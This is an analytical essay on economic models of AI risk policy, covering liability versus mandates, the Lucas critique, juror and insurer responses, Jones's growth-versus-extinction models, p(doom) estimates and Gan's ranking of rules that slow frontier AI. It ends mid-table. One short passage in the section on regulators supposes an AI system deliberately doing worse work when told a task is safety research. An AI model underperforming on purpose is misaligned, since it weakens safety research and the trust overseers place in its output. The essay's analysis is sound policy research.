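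In 2006, before the US government had a common method for valuing emissions cuts, the agency that sets fuel economy standards decided that the benefit of lower emissions was too uncertain to include. A federal court rejected this, noting that the value was "certainly not zero". In 2008, the agency proposed $7 a ton, the average of a $14 estimate and zero. Five months later, it was using $2 for damage to the United States alone and $33 for damage to the whole world.

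Metcalf and Stock defend using the models without claiming that they are accurate. They want the government to treat the social cost of carbon as the provisional result of a process with public methods, outside review and regular updates. They think this is better than letting each agency pick a value or asking a panel of experts to agree on one without models. They also cite another defender, John Weyant, who thinks much of the uncertainty comes from gaps in scientific and economic knowledge and would remain if everyone stopped using the models.

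Pindyck proposes asking experts directly for plausible catastrophic outcomes and their probabilities, then doing a simple calculation. He compares this to Cold War studies of nuclear war, which also had no data for estimating the probability. Both sides rely on expert judgement where evidence runs out, but they disagree about whether a large model makes that judgement easier or harder to examine. A model with three or four uncertain inputs and a published table of results can make it easier. Pindyck's complaint has more force against models with dozens of equations, which few readers can check.

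The argument from necessity applies only partly to AI. A government that does nothing because k is unknown has still chosen a policy, the present law, so ignorance of k is a poor argument for delay. But the argument doesn't help a government choose between strict liability and a mandate, because neither is obviously wrong in the way that a social cost of carbon of zero is.

AI modellers also have less evidence to work with than climate modellers. By 2007, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change could draw on 22 peer-reviewed studies of how strongly temperature responds to carbon dioxide, and Pindyck still thought economists were understating the uncertainty. By contrast, the hazard in Gan's numerical scenario comes from the judgement of one forecasting group.

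### Ranking policies without knowing the parameters

Jacob Marschak, an economist who helped develop the theory of identification, pointed out in 1953 that a decision may not require every parameter of a model. A company choosing its most profitable level of output can learn from its own past profits if the tax on its product stays the same. It needs to know more about demand and costs only if the tax will change. James Heckman later gave the name "Marschak's maxim" to the principle of working out which combination of parameters a decision depends on and trying to identify only that combination. In the example of the scale, a lift operator trying to avoid overloading the lift needs only the combined weight.

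The maxim is the best answer to a blanket dismissal of calibrated models, and it works well in the AI example. The size of the catastrophe is perhaps the hardest quantity to estimate. If the harm is 100,000 instead of 1,000, both social costs are far higher, but the policies' ranking still reverses at a k of 0.77, because the company's behaviour depends on what it might have to pay, which is the same in both cases. Once the harm is above about 850, the better policy is the one that leads to more care. A government can therefore rank the two policies without putting a price on extinction, provided it can predict whether a company with 100 at stake would spend more or less than 4.

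Other rankings can be made without knowing k. Under the present law, the social cost is 201 if k is 0.5, 101 if k is 1 and 51 if k is 2. Both reforms do much better throughout the identified set. Given the model, the data are enough to reject the present law, but not to choose between the reforms.

The government could also adopt both reforms. The company would then spend at least 4, and more if strict liability would lead it to spend more. The social cost would be 25.6 if k is 0.5, 9.0 if k is 1 and 4.1 if k is 2, which matches the better of the two reforms in each case. This also holds under the alternative formula for accidents. Adopting both would be less attractive if running both systems were expensive or if the company responded by leaving the market, but a government could investigate those problems without knowing k.

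Similarly, in climate policy, economists who disagree tenfold about the right carbon tax can still agree that some tax is better than none. A measure that reduces emissions for $10 a ton is worthwhile whether the social cost of carbon is $12, as Nordhaus estimated in 2011, or more than $200, as Stern's study implied, but a measure that costs $50 a ton is worthwhile only on Stern's figures. Pindyck himself favours acting now, as a form of insurance, and sees a case for starting with a carbon tax at about the government's figure and adjusting it later.

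Even when following Marschak's maxim, the combination of parameters a decision depends on may be no easier to identify than the parameters themselves. If the government can adopt only one of the two AI reforms, it has to know whether k is above or below 0.77, but the company's present spending is equally consistent with either. The government then needs new evidence, such as the response to a smaller change in liability, or a rule for choosing under ignorance. One such rule is minimax regret, which selects the option with the smallest worst-case shortfall from the best one.

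## When firms, courts and AI systems respond to the rule

A government that knew exactly how effective a company's care is under the present law could still choose the wrong policy if the new law changed that effectiveness, or changed how courts and insurers treat the company. A model can predict the effects of an untried rule only if some of its parameters are policy-invariant, meaning they keep their values when the policy changes.

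### Old equations and new policies

In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas criticized how economists then compared policies. They estimated equations for consumption, investment and prices from past data, then put the new tax rates or spending into those equations without changing the coefficients. But people base their decisions partly on what they expect the government to do. A new policy changes those expectations and therefore the decisions that the equations describe, so the old coefficients no longer apply.

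One of Lucas's examples is a tax credit that pays part of the cost of new machinery. Suppose a machine costs $100 and loses 15 percent of its value in a year, and the firm could earn 14 percent on its money elsewhere. If we ignore taxes on profits, having the machine for a year costs the firm $29, which is $14 in lost returns and $15 in lost value. A permanent 10 percent credit makes every machine a tenth cheaper, now and later, so the yearly cost also falls by a tenth, to $26.10. But if the credit will end next year, the firm pays $90 today for a machine that will still be worth $85 in a year, so the yearly cost falls to $17.60.

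A temporary credit therefore saves the firm $11.40, almost four times as much as a permanent one. The effect is larger still if firms delay purchases while they wait for the credit to return. Lucas calculated that if the credit returns after five years on average and lasts for one year, switching it on has about 4.5 times the effect of a permanent credit, though he thought the true multiple was probably somewhat smaller. In one of the best studies of its kind, Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had assumed that firms regarded every tax change as permanent.

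A model can forecast well while policy stays the same, so a good forecasting record doesn't show that it can compare policies. Forecasting only a few months ahead doesn't solve the problem, because some policy changes, such as a tax surcharge that everyone knows is temporary, alter behaviour immediately.

A structural model is meant to solve this problem by holding fixed only what people want and what they can do, which economists call "deep" parameters. In the example of the AI company that spends $1 billion a year on care, spending rises with liability, while k, the effectiveness of care, stays the same.

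Estrella and Fuhrer (1999), in *Are "Deep" Parameters Stable?*, give two reasons why such a model can still fail. The modeller may be wrong about people's aims and constraints, or about how they form expectations. In either case, the supposedly deep parameters will reflect the error and change when the policy changes.

For example, k might depend on the rule. A company facing strict liability has a reason to buy whatever prevents the most harm, but under a mandate to spend $4 billion, it might buy whatever is easiest to show an inspector. If k is 2 under both policies, the mandate is better. But strict liability is better if the extra precautions the company buys under the mandate are less than about 46 percent as effective as those it would have chosen itself.

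### Evidence from monetary policy

Macroeconomists have tested how much the Lucas critique matters in practice. Many of their tests use a policy change around 1979, when Paul Volcker became chairman of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, and it began setting interest rates differently. If people responded strongly to the change, equations estimated on earlier data should have fit later data poorly.

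Estrella and Fuhrer used US data from 1966 to 1997 to test whether models stayed stable over time. One model predicted inflation and output from past data, the type of model Lucas had criticised. The others assumed that people look ahead and choose what is best for themselves. When Estrella and Fuhrer split the data at 1979, the backward-looking model passed, because the difference between the two periods was small enough to be due to chance. The forward-looking models failed, even though economists had designed them to hold up when policy changed. But the backward-looking model also failed, with a break in 1983, when Estrella and Fuhrer searched for the most likely break date instead of assuming one.

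In *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, Rudebusch (2002) tried to explain why the older type of model had held up so well. He simulated an economy of forward-looking people and changed the central bank's rule halfway through, by about as much as the Federal Reserve had changed its own, so the Lucas critique was true in this economy by construction. He then fitted a backward-looking model to the simulated data and used a standard test to look for a break.

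The median detection rate was 6 percent, barely above the 5 percent expected from false alarms, and the highest was 15.8 percent. The model's coefficients changed, but only slightly. When Rudebusch made the economy about twice as sensitive to interest rates, the highest detection rate rose to 45 percent.

Lubik and Surico (2006) argue in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models* that the standard test for a break in a model's equations after a policy change often misses real breaks. The test assumes that the unexplained ups and downs in the data are equally large before and after the change, but a new policy can alter their size too, which makes a break harder to detect. In their simulations, the standard test detected a real break in the output equation 3 percent of the time and in the inflation equation 9 percent of the time. Correcting for the change in the size of the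 ups and downs raised these rates to 17 and 45 percent. In US data from 1960 to 2005, the standard test found no break in either equation, but the corrected test found one in both.

The three papers appeared in journals in 2003, 2005 and 2010. Lubik and Surico seem right about the tests, because when a test misses a real break more than nine times in ten, its failure to find one is poor evidence that nothing changed. But they simulated a drastic change in policy, in which the central bank went from responding too weakly to control inflation to responding strongly enough. When they simulated a milder change, the corrected test found the break only 16 percent of the time for output and 23 percent for inflation.

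A model fitted under one policy may therefore work reasonably well under a similar one. Rudebusch warns against relying on this for policies outside historical experience, and several proposals for AI are far outside it. For example, no government has capped the monthly chance of a catastrophe. Even with decades of quarterly data, macroeconomists disagreed about whether behaviour had changed.

### Jurors and legal thresholds

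Models of AI liability need a value for the chance that a company will have to pay for harm. That chance may depend on the liability rule if jurors change their findings to avoid a result they think is unfair. In many American courts, jurors divide the fault for an accident in percentages, and in some states a one-point difference at a threshold decides whether the victim gets anything.

In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether people shift fault around these thresholds. They recruited 199 Americans as mock jurors and gave each two of four stories about accidental harm involving generative AI, such as the loss of a business's data. Jurors first divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI system and the system itself. They then learned that an AI system can't legally be at fault, and divided the fault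 again among the other three.

In the last phase, the jurors learned how the law uses fault to determine payments. They could revise their percentages while a calculator showed how much each party would pay. About a third of the jurors, chosen at random, learned only about rules without thresholds, and the rest learned about one of four rules with a threshold.

| Rule | Effect of the threshold | Increase in findings on the victim's side of it (95% confidence interval) |
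|---|---|---|
| Joint and several liability | A company with any fault can owe everything the victim is due | 0.6 points (−6.4 to 7.5) |
| Joint and several liability from 51% | The same, but only for a company with at least 51% of the fault | 6.8 points (−1.3 to 14.9) |
| Contributory negligence | A victim with any fault gets nothing | 2.2 points (−2.3 to 6.6) |
| 50% bar | A victim with at least half the fault gets nothing | 4.7 points (−3.0 to 12.5) |

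No single rule had a statistically clear effect, but pooling them gives an increase of 3.9 points (confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6). Jurors who knew about a threshold crossed it in only 10 of 258 cases. Jurors in the comparison group, who had not heard of the threshold, crossed it in 3 of 131.

Some of the crossings look deliberate. One juror raised the company's share of the fault from 10 percent to exactly 51, and justified this with an assumption about data safety that wasn't in the story. Another lowered the victim's share from 50 percent to 49 and gave the same reasons as before. Jurors who explained a crossing usually offered a new argument about the facts and didn't mention the money.

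Jurors rarely crossed the threshold, partly because of where they started. In almost half of the 258 cases, they were already on the victim's side of it or far from it. In the 137 cases where they started near the threshold on the side that hurts the victim, they crossed it 8 times, or about 6 percent of the time.

Real juries might respond more strongly, because they deliberate together and face an actual victim. Nguyen and colleagues cite Best and Donohue, who found that juries were less likely to assign the victim more than half the fault in states where doing so would leave the victim with nothing. But those states may differ from the others in ways that also affect verdicts.

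A shift as small as the one in the experiment would leave many rankings unchanged. In Shavell's example, the break-even chance of having to pay is about 62 percent, so a modeller who estimates the chance of having to pay at 90 percent could be wrong by 7.6 points in either direction without changing the ranking.

The earlier phases point to a bigger problem for modellers, who may overestimate a company's liability if they assume that it will pay for the AI system's share of the fault. This can happen wherever payment depends on percentages of fault. About 36 percent of the jurors blamed the AI system itself in at least one story. Once they could no longer do so, they moved some of that blame to the victim or the user in 71 of 97 cases. In 26 of 95 cases, the victim and user received more blame than they would have if the system's share had been divided in proportion to the others' existing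 shares of fault.

### Insurers that withdraw

Insurers can change the effect of a liability rule much more abruptly than jurors can. They wrote most current corporate policies before generative AI became widespread, so those policies generally cover harm from AI. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, suggests that this will soon change. It cites a news report that state regulators have approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage. More than 60 insurers filed for such exclusions in 2026.

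A few specialist insurers sell cover for AI, but they offer at most $25 million to $50 million per customer, while some lawsuits involve billions. According to CSIS, the main problem is that insurers can't see which AI systems their customers use or how carefully the customers manage them, so they can't set a price. The number of lawsuits is also growing quickly.

This retreat shows that insurers can withdraw from a whole category of risk within a year or two, although it began under existing law and so doesn't show how they would react to strict liability. A modeller who calibrates a firm's ability to pay while it still has insurance could greatly overestimate what victims would recover under a new rule if insurers later withdrew.

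Losing insurance could make a company more or less safe. Without insurance, the company has more reason to be careful, but no insurer pressing it to be. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, insurers can, for example, charge riskier customers more and refuse to pay if a customer breaks the terms of the policy. A small company that loses its cover might also become judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages it owes.

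Some companies may stop using AI if they cannot get insurance for it. CSIS compares this to 2012, when American and European sanctions cut off insurance for tankers carrying Iranian oil. Most of the world's tankers stopped carrying it because they could not dock at major ports without insurance. If the same happened with AI, a liability rule meant to make companies more careful would instead work mainly by reducing their use of AI, and an economic model without insurers would miss this.

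### Regulators and AI systems

Governments don't always apply rules as written. In June 2026, a US executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the most advanced AI models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

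A modeller who relied on the text of the order would have assumed that companies could refuse without consequences. Gan's comparison of limits on development also assumes that AI companies follow the rules as written. Lucas thought economists could predict how people respond to a policy only if those people understood the rule behind it. The Information reported that in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about its framework. A company that doesn't know whether its next model will need approval might delay the release, or rush it out before the rules tighten.

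AI systems that do safety research might also respond to a rule. Suppose an AI system did worse work when told that a task was safety research. A rule that led companies to label more of their work as safety research could then lower safety productivity, even if the economic model held that productivity constant.

### Allowing for the response

A modeller can include these responses in the model. In the example of the AI company, if k is 0.5, strict liability is better than the mandate as long as the company expects to lose its $100 billion in assets after an accident. Suppose juries are reluctant to impose such a large penalty, so the company has only a probability s of paying it. Under strict liability, the company then spends 1 + 2 × ln(10s) billion dollars on care. If s is less than about 45 percent, this is below the mandate's $4 billion, and the mandate becomes the better policy.

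A government may not know the chance s, but it can ask lawyers whether it is likely to be above or below 45 percent. Adopting both policies would keep care at $4 billion or more whatever the juries did, as long as the company complied with the mandate.

Economists cannot model every response in this way. Lubik and Surico point out that modern macroeconomic models often give the central bank a simple fixed rule instead of modelling its aims, so they may be open to the Lucas critique themselves. Similarly, a model of how juries or insurers react needs its own parameters, which a new law might also change.

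Another option is to use the model only for small changes. Lubik and Surico borrow the term "modest" from Leeper and Zha for changes too small to alter people's behaviour noticeably. A model calibrated under today's law may be a reasonable guide to slightly higher liability, even if it is a poor guide to a tenfold increase. But a small legal change can have a large effect if it leads insurers to exclude a risk.

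A government could also raise liability in stages and update the model after each one. This works only if the modeller knows what the company expects to happen next. Suppose k is 2 and the government doubles the company's expected liability from $10 billion to $20 billion. If the company expected no further increase, it would spend about $0.35 billion more on care. If it expected liability to reach $100 billion soon, and prepared immediately because building a safety team takes time, it would spend $1.15 billion more.

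A modeller who thinks the company is responding to a liability of $20 billion will conclude that k is about 0.6. At that value, strict liability would be better than the mandate, so the modeller will recommend it even though the mandate is actually better. Lucas advised policymakers to take citizens "into their confidence" if they want to forecast how citizens will respond. If the government had announced the planned increases, the modeller would have known that the company was preparing for a liability of $100 billion and correctly calculated that k is 2.

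## Models of how much to spend on AI risk

In some economic models of AI risk, a single decision-maker chooses for everybody. These models leave out companies, juries and insurers, so nobody reacts to a rule. They address how much danger society should accept from AI and how much it should spend to reduce that danger, which are questions that come before the choice between liability and regulation. Because the models have few parameters, readers can trace a recommendation back to the numbers behind it.

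### Accepting risk for faster growth

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) imagines an AI system that makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year while it runs. Each year it runs, there is also a small chance, δ, that everyone dies. Society chooses how many years, T, to run the system, after which growth stops. The chance of survival is e^(−δT), and the survivors consume e^(0.1T) times as much as people do today.

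Society should keep the system running until another year's risk outweighs another year's growth. This happens when a year of life is worth 0.10/δ times a year's consumption, where δ is the annual risk. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and annual consumption is about $40,000 per person, so the ratio today is about 6. If δ is 1 percent, society should stop when the ratio reaches 10.

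How long that takes depends on the curvature of utility, γ, which describes how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. The ratio then rises so slowly that consumption has to grow 55-fold before the ratio reaches 10. That takes 40 years and carries a 33 percent chance of extinction.

If γ is 2, wellbeing cannot rise above 7 on a scale where today's level is 6, so even infinite consumption would raise it by only a sixth. Society should then stop after 4.5 years, when consumption has grown by 57 percent and the cumulative risk of extinction has reached 4 percent. If γ is 3, it should stop after 2.4 years, when the risk has reached 2 percent.

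If δ is 2 percent, society should never start running the system, whatever the curvature, because today's ratio of 6 is already above 0.10/0.02, or 5. Curvature greatly affects how long to run the system but not whether to start. The break-even δ is about 1.7 percent, which falls between the values of 1 and 2 percent that Jones describes as "completely made up".

In Jones's second model, society either adopts AI permanently, which carries a one-time chance of extinction, or never adopts it and grows by 2 percent a year. AI might also cut the death rate from 1 to 0.5 percent a year, which would double life expectancy to 200 years. The table shows the largest chance of extinction that society should accept.

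| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

Longer lives matter so much because the ceiling on wellbeing doesn't limit their value. Jones discounts future wellbeing by 1 percent a year on top of the death rate, so halving the death rate cuts the total discount from 2 percent to 1.5 percent. A constant stream of wellbeing is then worth a third more, enough to justify a 25 percent chance of losing it.

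A risk of 1 percent is acceptable in every case in the table. At 10 percent, the decision depends on whether γ is close to 1 and, if it isn't, on whether AI will make people live much longer. Giving more weight to the future can lower or raise the acceptable risk. With infinite consumption and a γ of 2, a much lower discount rate reduces it from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if the death rate stays the same, but raises it from 30 to 91 percent if the death rate halves.

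Jones lists several omissions from the models and did not aim for an exact answer. The models treat a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population, though many people would think it far worse. They also leave out safety research and the option of waiting until AI is safer.

### A corrected table of pauses

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, adds the option of waiting, as well as ordinary growth of 2 percent a year when AI is not running. With a γ close to 1 and a risk of 1 percent a year, adding ordinary growth alone cuts the best running time from 37 years to 15.

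The author then assumes that a six-month pause would reduce the yearly risk from 1 percent to 0.95 or 0.9 percent. The pause is worthwhile only if curvature is low and either the discount rate is low or the pause lowers the risk to 0.9 percent. Otherwise, the loss from delaying growth is greater than the gain in safety.

Another table in the post gives the best length of pause if the risk keeps falling throughout the pause. In August 2025, the author added a notice that the code behind this table had mistakenly found local optima, which are better than similar choices but not necessarily the best overall. A short pause can do more harm than good even when a pause of many years would be worthwhile because it would let society run a safer system for longer. The original table remains in the post, but the corrected code revealed cases in which it was best to pause. A mistake in solving a model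 can therefore reverse a ranking even if the equations and parameters are right.

### Deriving the spending share

Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, assumes that society will develop AI and asks how much to spend on safety. He starts by comparing AI risk to the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4 percent of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent.

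In the model, a person with income y spends x on reducing the risk and consumes the rest, c. The chance of extinction, δ(x), falls as spending rises. Survivors enjoy a future worth V, after discounting. At the best level of spending, the last dollar spent on safety adds as much expected wellbeing as the last dollar of consumption:

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × V

Here u′(c) is the wellbeing from one more dollar of consumption, and −δ′(x) is the fall in the chance of extinction from one more dollar of spending. Multiplying both sides by x and dividing by u′(c) × c gives:

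x/c = [−δ′(x) × x/δ(x)] × δ(x) × [V/(u′(c) × c)]

If s is the share of income that goes to safety, x/c is the same as s/(1 − s). The first term on the right is the effectiveness of spending, which is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. The second is the risk itself, and the third is the value of future life, measured in years of consumption. So:

s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of future life

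US agencies value a life at around $10 million, or about 180 times a year's consumption of $56,000. Jones multiplies the 180 by deliberately low values for the other two terms, an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1 percent. The product is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8 percent.

Jones's July 2025 slides reach the same 1.8 percent with an effectiveness of 0.1 and a risk of 0.1 percent. The August 2025 slides return to the original values. The two versions give the same result because risk and effectiveness each differ by a factor of ten, in opposite directions. In both, raising spending by 1 percent reduces the chance of extinction by one in a million.

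This illustrates Marschak's maxim. Somebody who thinks the danger is large but hard to reduce can agree on a budget with somebody who thinks it is small but easy to reduce, as long as they agree on how much safety the money buys, which is the product of effectiveness and risk. But nobody has measured that product either. If it is ten times higher than Jones assumed, the formula gives about 15 percent of income, and if it is ten times lower, about 0.2 percent.

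### Why 1 percent survives most of the variations

For the full calculation, Jones assumes a 1 percent chance that extinction occurs after ten years. Spending can eliminate at most half of this risk, and spending a full year's GDP would eliminate a quarter of it. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP each year for those ten years.

Changing one assumption at a time produces results from above 5 percent to 29.5 percent. The highest figure comes from giving weight to a future population as large as the present one. Halving either the risk or the value of life gives 8.3 percent, because these two numbers also enter the equation only as a product.

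Jones then draws the parameters at random 10 million times. The best amount to spend averages 8.1 percent of GDP. It is at least 1 percent of GDP in 65.1 percent of the runs and zero in 33.1 percent, so fewer than 2 percent fall in between.

If society should spend anything, it should therefore almost always spend at least 1 percent. Above that point, the best amount rises steeply with the risk and the effectiveness of spending. Moderate changes to the parameters leave it above 1 percent but can easily halve or double it. The share of runs above 1 percent also depends on the ranges Jones chose. He drew the risk uniformly from 0 to 2 percent, and when he extends that range to 10 percent, the average best amount rises to 20.7 percent.

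But the spending shares are too high for the assumptions behind them. According to the August slides, spending a year's GDP would reduce the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $25,000 per person, but it would cost a year's consumption, $56,000. The first dollars spent would do more good than later ones, but even they would each buy only about 60 cents' worth of safety. Spending the recommended 15.8 percent would cost each person about $88,000 over ten years and reduce the risk by a third of a percentage point, a reduction worth about $33,000.

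The model measures spending as a share of ten years' income but values life in single years of consumption, so a ten-year sacrifice counts as if it lasted one year. Jones avoids this mismatch of units in the draft's introduction, where he spreads a willingness to pay of $100,000 over the years before the risk arrives.

Dividing the value of life by ten fixes the mismatch and changes the result as much as dividing the risk by ten. The 15.8 percent is therefore correct for an extinction risk of 10 percent, and the 8.3 percent for a risk of 5 percent. If the risk is 1 percent, the best amount to spend is zero when only people alive today count, and about 5 percent of GDP when future people get the weight that produced the 29.5 percent. Only about one in six of the random draws would then justify any spending for the sake of people alive today, compared with two-thirds in the draft.

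The abstract of the published chapter, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), still describes spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year as justified in most of the scenarios considered. With the draft's other baseline values and the corrected units, spending is worthwhile only if the extinction risk is above about 2.4 percent. The August slides end by proposing a smaller amount, a third of 1 percent of GDP, or about $100 billion.

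### A second calibration

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach much more cautious conclusions about whether to develop AI at all. "P(doom)" is an informal name for the probability that AI will cause human extinction. They compare a world growing by 1.75 percent a year with one in which AI takes over the main decisions and growth accelerates, and calculate how much risk would cancel out the benefit.

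In their main case, AI raises growth to 30 percent a year and the discount rate is 3 percent. If the danger is immediate extinction, the largest acceptable chance is 45 percent with a curvature of 1, 0.28 percent with a curvature of 1.5, and about 0.001 percent with a curvature of 2. With a curvature of 0.7, any risk short of certain extinction is acceptable. Certain but delayed extinction is acceptable with a curvature of 1 if it comes at least 42 years after the takeover. With a curvature of 1.5, which they consider realistic, the delay has to be at least 196 years.

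Like Jones, Growiec and Prettner find that curvature matters a great deal, but their limits are far lower once curvature is above 1. Much of the difference comes from how each values life. Jones sets the level of wellbeing so that a year of life is worth six years' consumption, in line with US estimates. Growiec and Prettner instead set wellbeing to zero at the minimum consumption needed for survival. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum, which would mean an American could survive on little more than a dollar a year. With a curvature of 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 years' consumption.

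If a year of life were worth six years' consumption and everything else stayed the same, the acceptable risk in their main case would be about 16 percent instead of 0.28 percent. Economists have a lot of evidence on how much people pay to avoid dangers to their lives. This is therefore one of the few disagreements between AI risk models that existing data can largely resolve, and the data support a value much closer to Jones's.

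Growiec and Prettner also calculate what society would pay for safety if nobody could stop AI development. Even with a curvature of 1, it would give up 87.5 percent of its consumption every year to remove a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction. They conclude that society invests far too little in safety research. But the calculation assumes that the payment eliminates the risk entirely, so it leaves out the effectiveness of spending, which largely determined whether Jones's model recommended any.

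### Where the probabilities come from

All of these results have to be compared with an estimate of the actual risk, and the available estimates come from expert judgement.

| Source | Estimate | Event |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | 75% | Loss of human control during an 18-month, full-speed passage to AI that outperforms top experts |
| Samotsvety, a forecasting group (2022) | 25% | Takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 |
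| Survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers | 5% or 10% (medians) | Existential catastrophe from AI, with the result depending on the wording |
| Metaculus, a forecasting website | About 3 percentage points | AI's contribution to the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 |
| "Superforecasters", people with excellent forecasting records | 0.38% | Human extinction from AI this century |

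Some of these numbers conflict less than they seem to. Someone who thinks there is a one-in-three chance of a full-speed passage this century, and a 75 percent chance of losing control if it happens, would put the overall chance at 25 percent. Using 25 percent instead of 75 in a model of the passage itself is therefore much more optimistic than that person's view. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, runs a model of such a passage with both values and calls them risk judgements rather than estimated probabilities.

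Growiec and Prettner break the probability of doom into four parts. Transformative AI, which could do every economically valuable task better than people, has to arrive (p₁) and take over (p₂). Its goals must also either conflict with human interests from the start (p₃) or come to conflict with them later without the system correcting itself (p₄). The overall probability is p₁ × p₂ × [p₃ + (1 − p₃) × p₄].

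No expert had estimated the four parts separately, so Growiec and Prettner chose values that would reproduce well-known overall estimates. For the superforecasters' 0.38 percent, they set p₁ to 20 percent and the other three to 10 percent. With these values, a takeover has only a 2 percent chance of happening, but the chance of doom if it happens is 19 percent. The limit of 0.28 percent in their model of whether to accept a takeover applies to the chance of doom given a takeover. That risk could be many times higher than the superforecasters' overall estimate of 0.38 percent, which looks close to the limit.

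Other combinations would also produce 0.38 percent, so the overall estimate does not determine the individual values. A government would want to know them, because research on keeping AI's goals compatible with human interests would reduce p₃ and p₄, while a ban on handing over certain decisions would reduce p₂.

Experts may also disagree because they have different catastrophes in mind. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue that analysts cannot assign sensible probabilities to AI disasters until they have described what might happen. They propose that one team write detailed scenarios and that insurance underwriters then estimate the probability and cost of each. The US government already asks insurers to do something similar for terrorism. In one exercise, it asked them to estimate their losses from a car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta, specifying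 the amount of radioactive caesium and the wind direction. Using detailed scenarios for AI would make estimates easier to compare and criticise, though the probabilities would still be judgements.

### Forecasting records

One way to choose between experts is to trust those who have predicted AI progress well. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while company leaders slightly overestimated it.

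Some of the misses were large. Todd, who was more optimistic than most forecasters, expected AI to score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026. It reached 94 percent by September. In a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024, the median forecast was that AI would not solve a famous open problem in mathematics until about 2054. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. But most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

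The AI Futures Project, the source of the 75 percent estimate, made the opposite mistake in *AI 2027*, its scenario of rapid AI development. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) reported in February, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. By July, their preliminary figure was 75 percent. Todd still ranks the scenario among the most accurate forecasts.

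This is a good reason to take the group's views on the speed of AI development seriously, but it is weak evidence for its estimate of catastrophe. Todd's scores concern quantities that people can check every few months, so forecasters can correct their methods when they miss. Todd did so by the end of 2025 and then forecast more accurately. Forecasters get no such feedback on extinction, and there might be nobody left to score their forecasts if it happened. Even if the world came safely through the 18-month passage, survival would favour a forecaster who had put the risk of catastrophe at 5 percent over one who had put it at 75 percent by less than 4 to 1.

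A poor record of forecasting AI capabilities is still relevant to part of a risk estimate. In Growiec and Prettner's breakdown of the superforecasters' estimate, transformative AI has a 20 percent chance of arriving. If the superforecasters underestimated progress and the true chance is 100 percent, the overall risk rises from 0.38 to 1.9 percent. Any further correction would have to come from changing the chance that AI takes over or the chance that its goals conflict with ours, and Todd's scores don't measure how well anyone judges either.

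## A calibrated ranking of rules that slow frontier AI

Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* uses one calibrated model to rank six rules that a government could use to reduce the danger from AI by slowing its development. The model has few enough inputs that we can trace the ranking back to the judgements behind it.

### The proposals behind the rules

Most of the rules come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which sets out four ways to slow American AI companies. The simplest is a temporary pause, which the government could enforce by making companies use all their computing power to serve customers. The government could instead set minimum shares of computing power, for example 70 percent for outside customers and 25 percent for safety research. Companies would have to publish the safety research, so they would gain little by passing off work on stronger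 models as safety work.

The government could also stop companies from using their newest AI models to do AI research, for example by allowing only models at least nine months old. The last option is to cap each company's risk, for example at 1 percent per month. Independent assessors would estimate the risk.

The AI Futures Project thinks a well-run ceiling would be the best of these. Fixed shares of computing power slow development mostly in its early stages. The group would rather have the extra time later, when AI systems are more dangerous and can do more of the safety research. But it warns that companies would pressure the assessors, and that a badly run ceiling could displace rules that are harder to game.

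Gan's main scenario produces the opposite order. Minimum shares cut the risk of catastrophe by 58.6 percentage points, and the ceiling cuts it by only 10.5.

### How the model works

The model covers the transition from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts. A company divides its computing power among customers, safety research and capability research, which makes its AI models stronger. At full speed, customers get 45 percent, safety research 5 percent and capability research 50 percent. Total computing power doubles every six months, and better AI models speed up the research that produces their successors. Progress is therefore slow at first and very fast at the end, with the second half of the capability scale taking only about three of the 18 months.

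Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, which protects against every later model:

hazard = (h + k × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

Here h is the danger from operating a model for a month, and k is the danger from each step to a stronger model. Both depend on how capable the models are. Adding 0.69 to S halves the hazard.

Slowing down gives safety research more time before the most dangerous models arrive. But the company also spends longer at each level of capability, which increases the risk from models already in operation. Whether a slower pace reduces total risk depends on how much protection the extra research provides.

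| Rule | What the company does in the main scenario |
|---|---|
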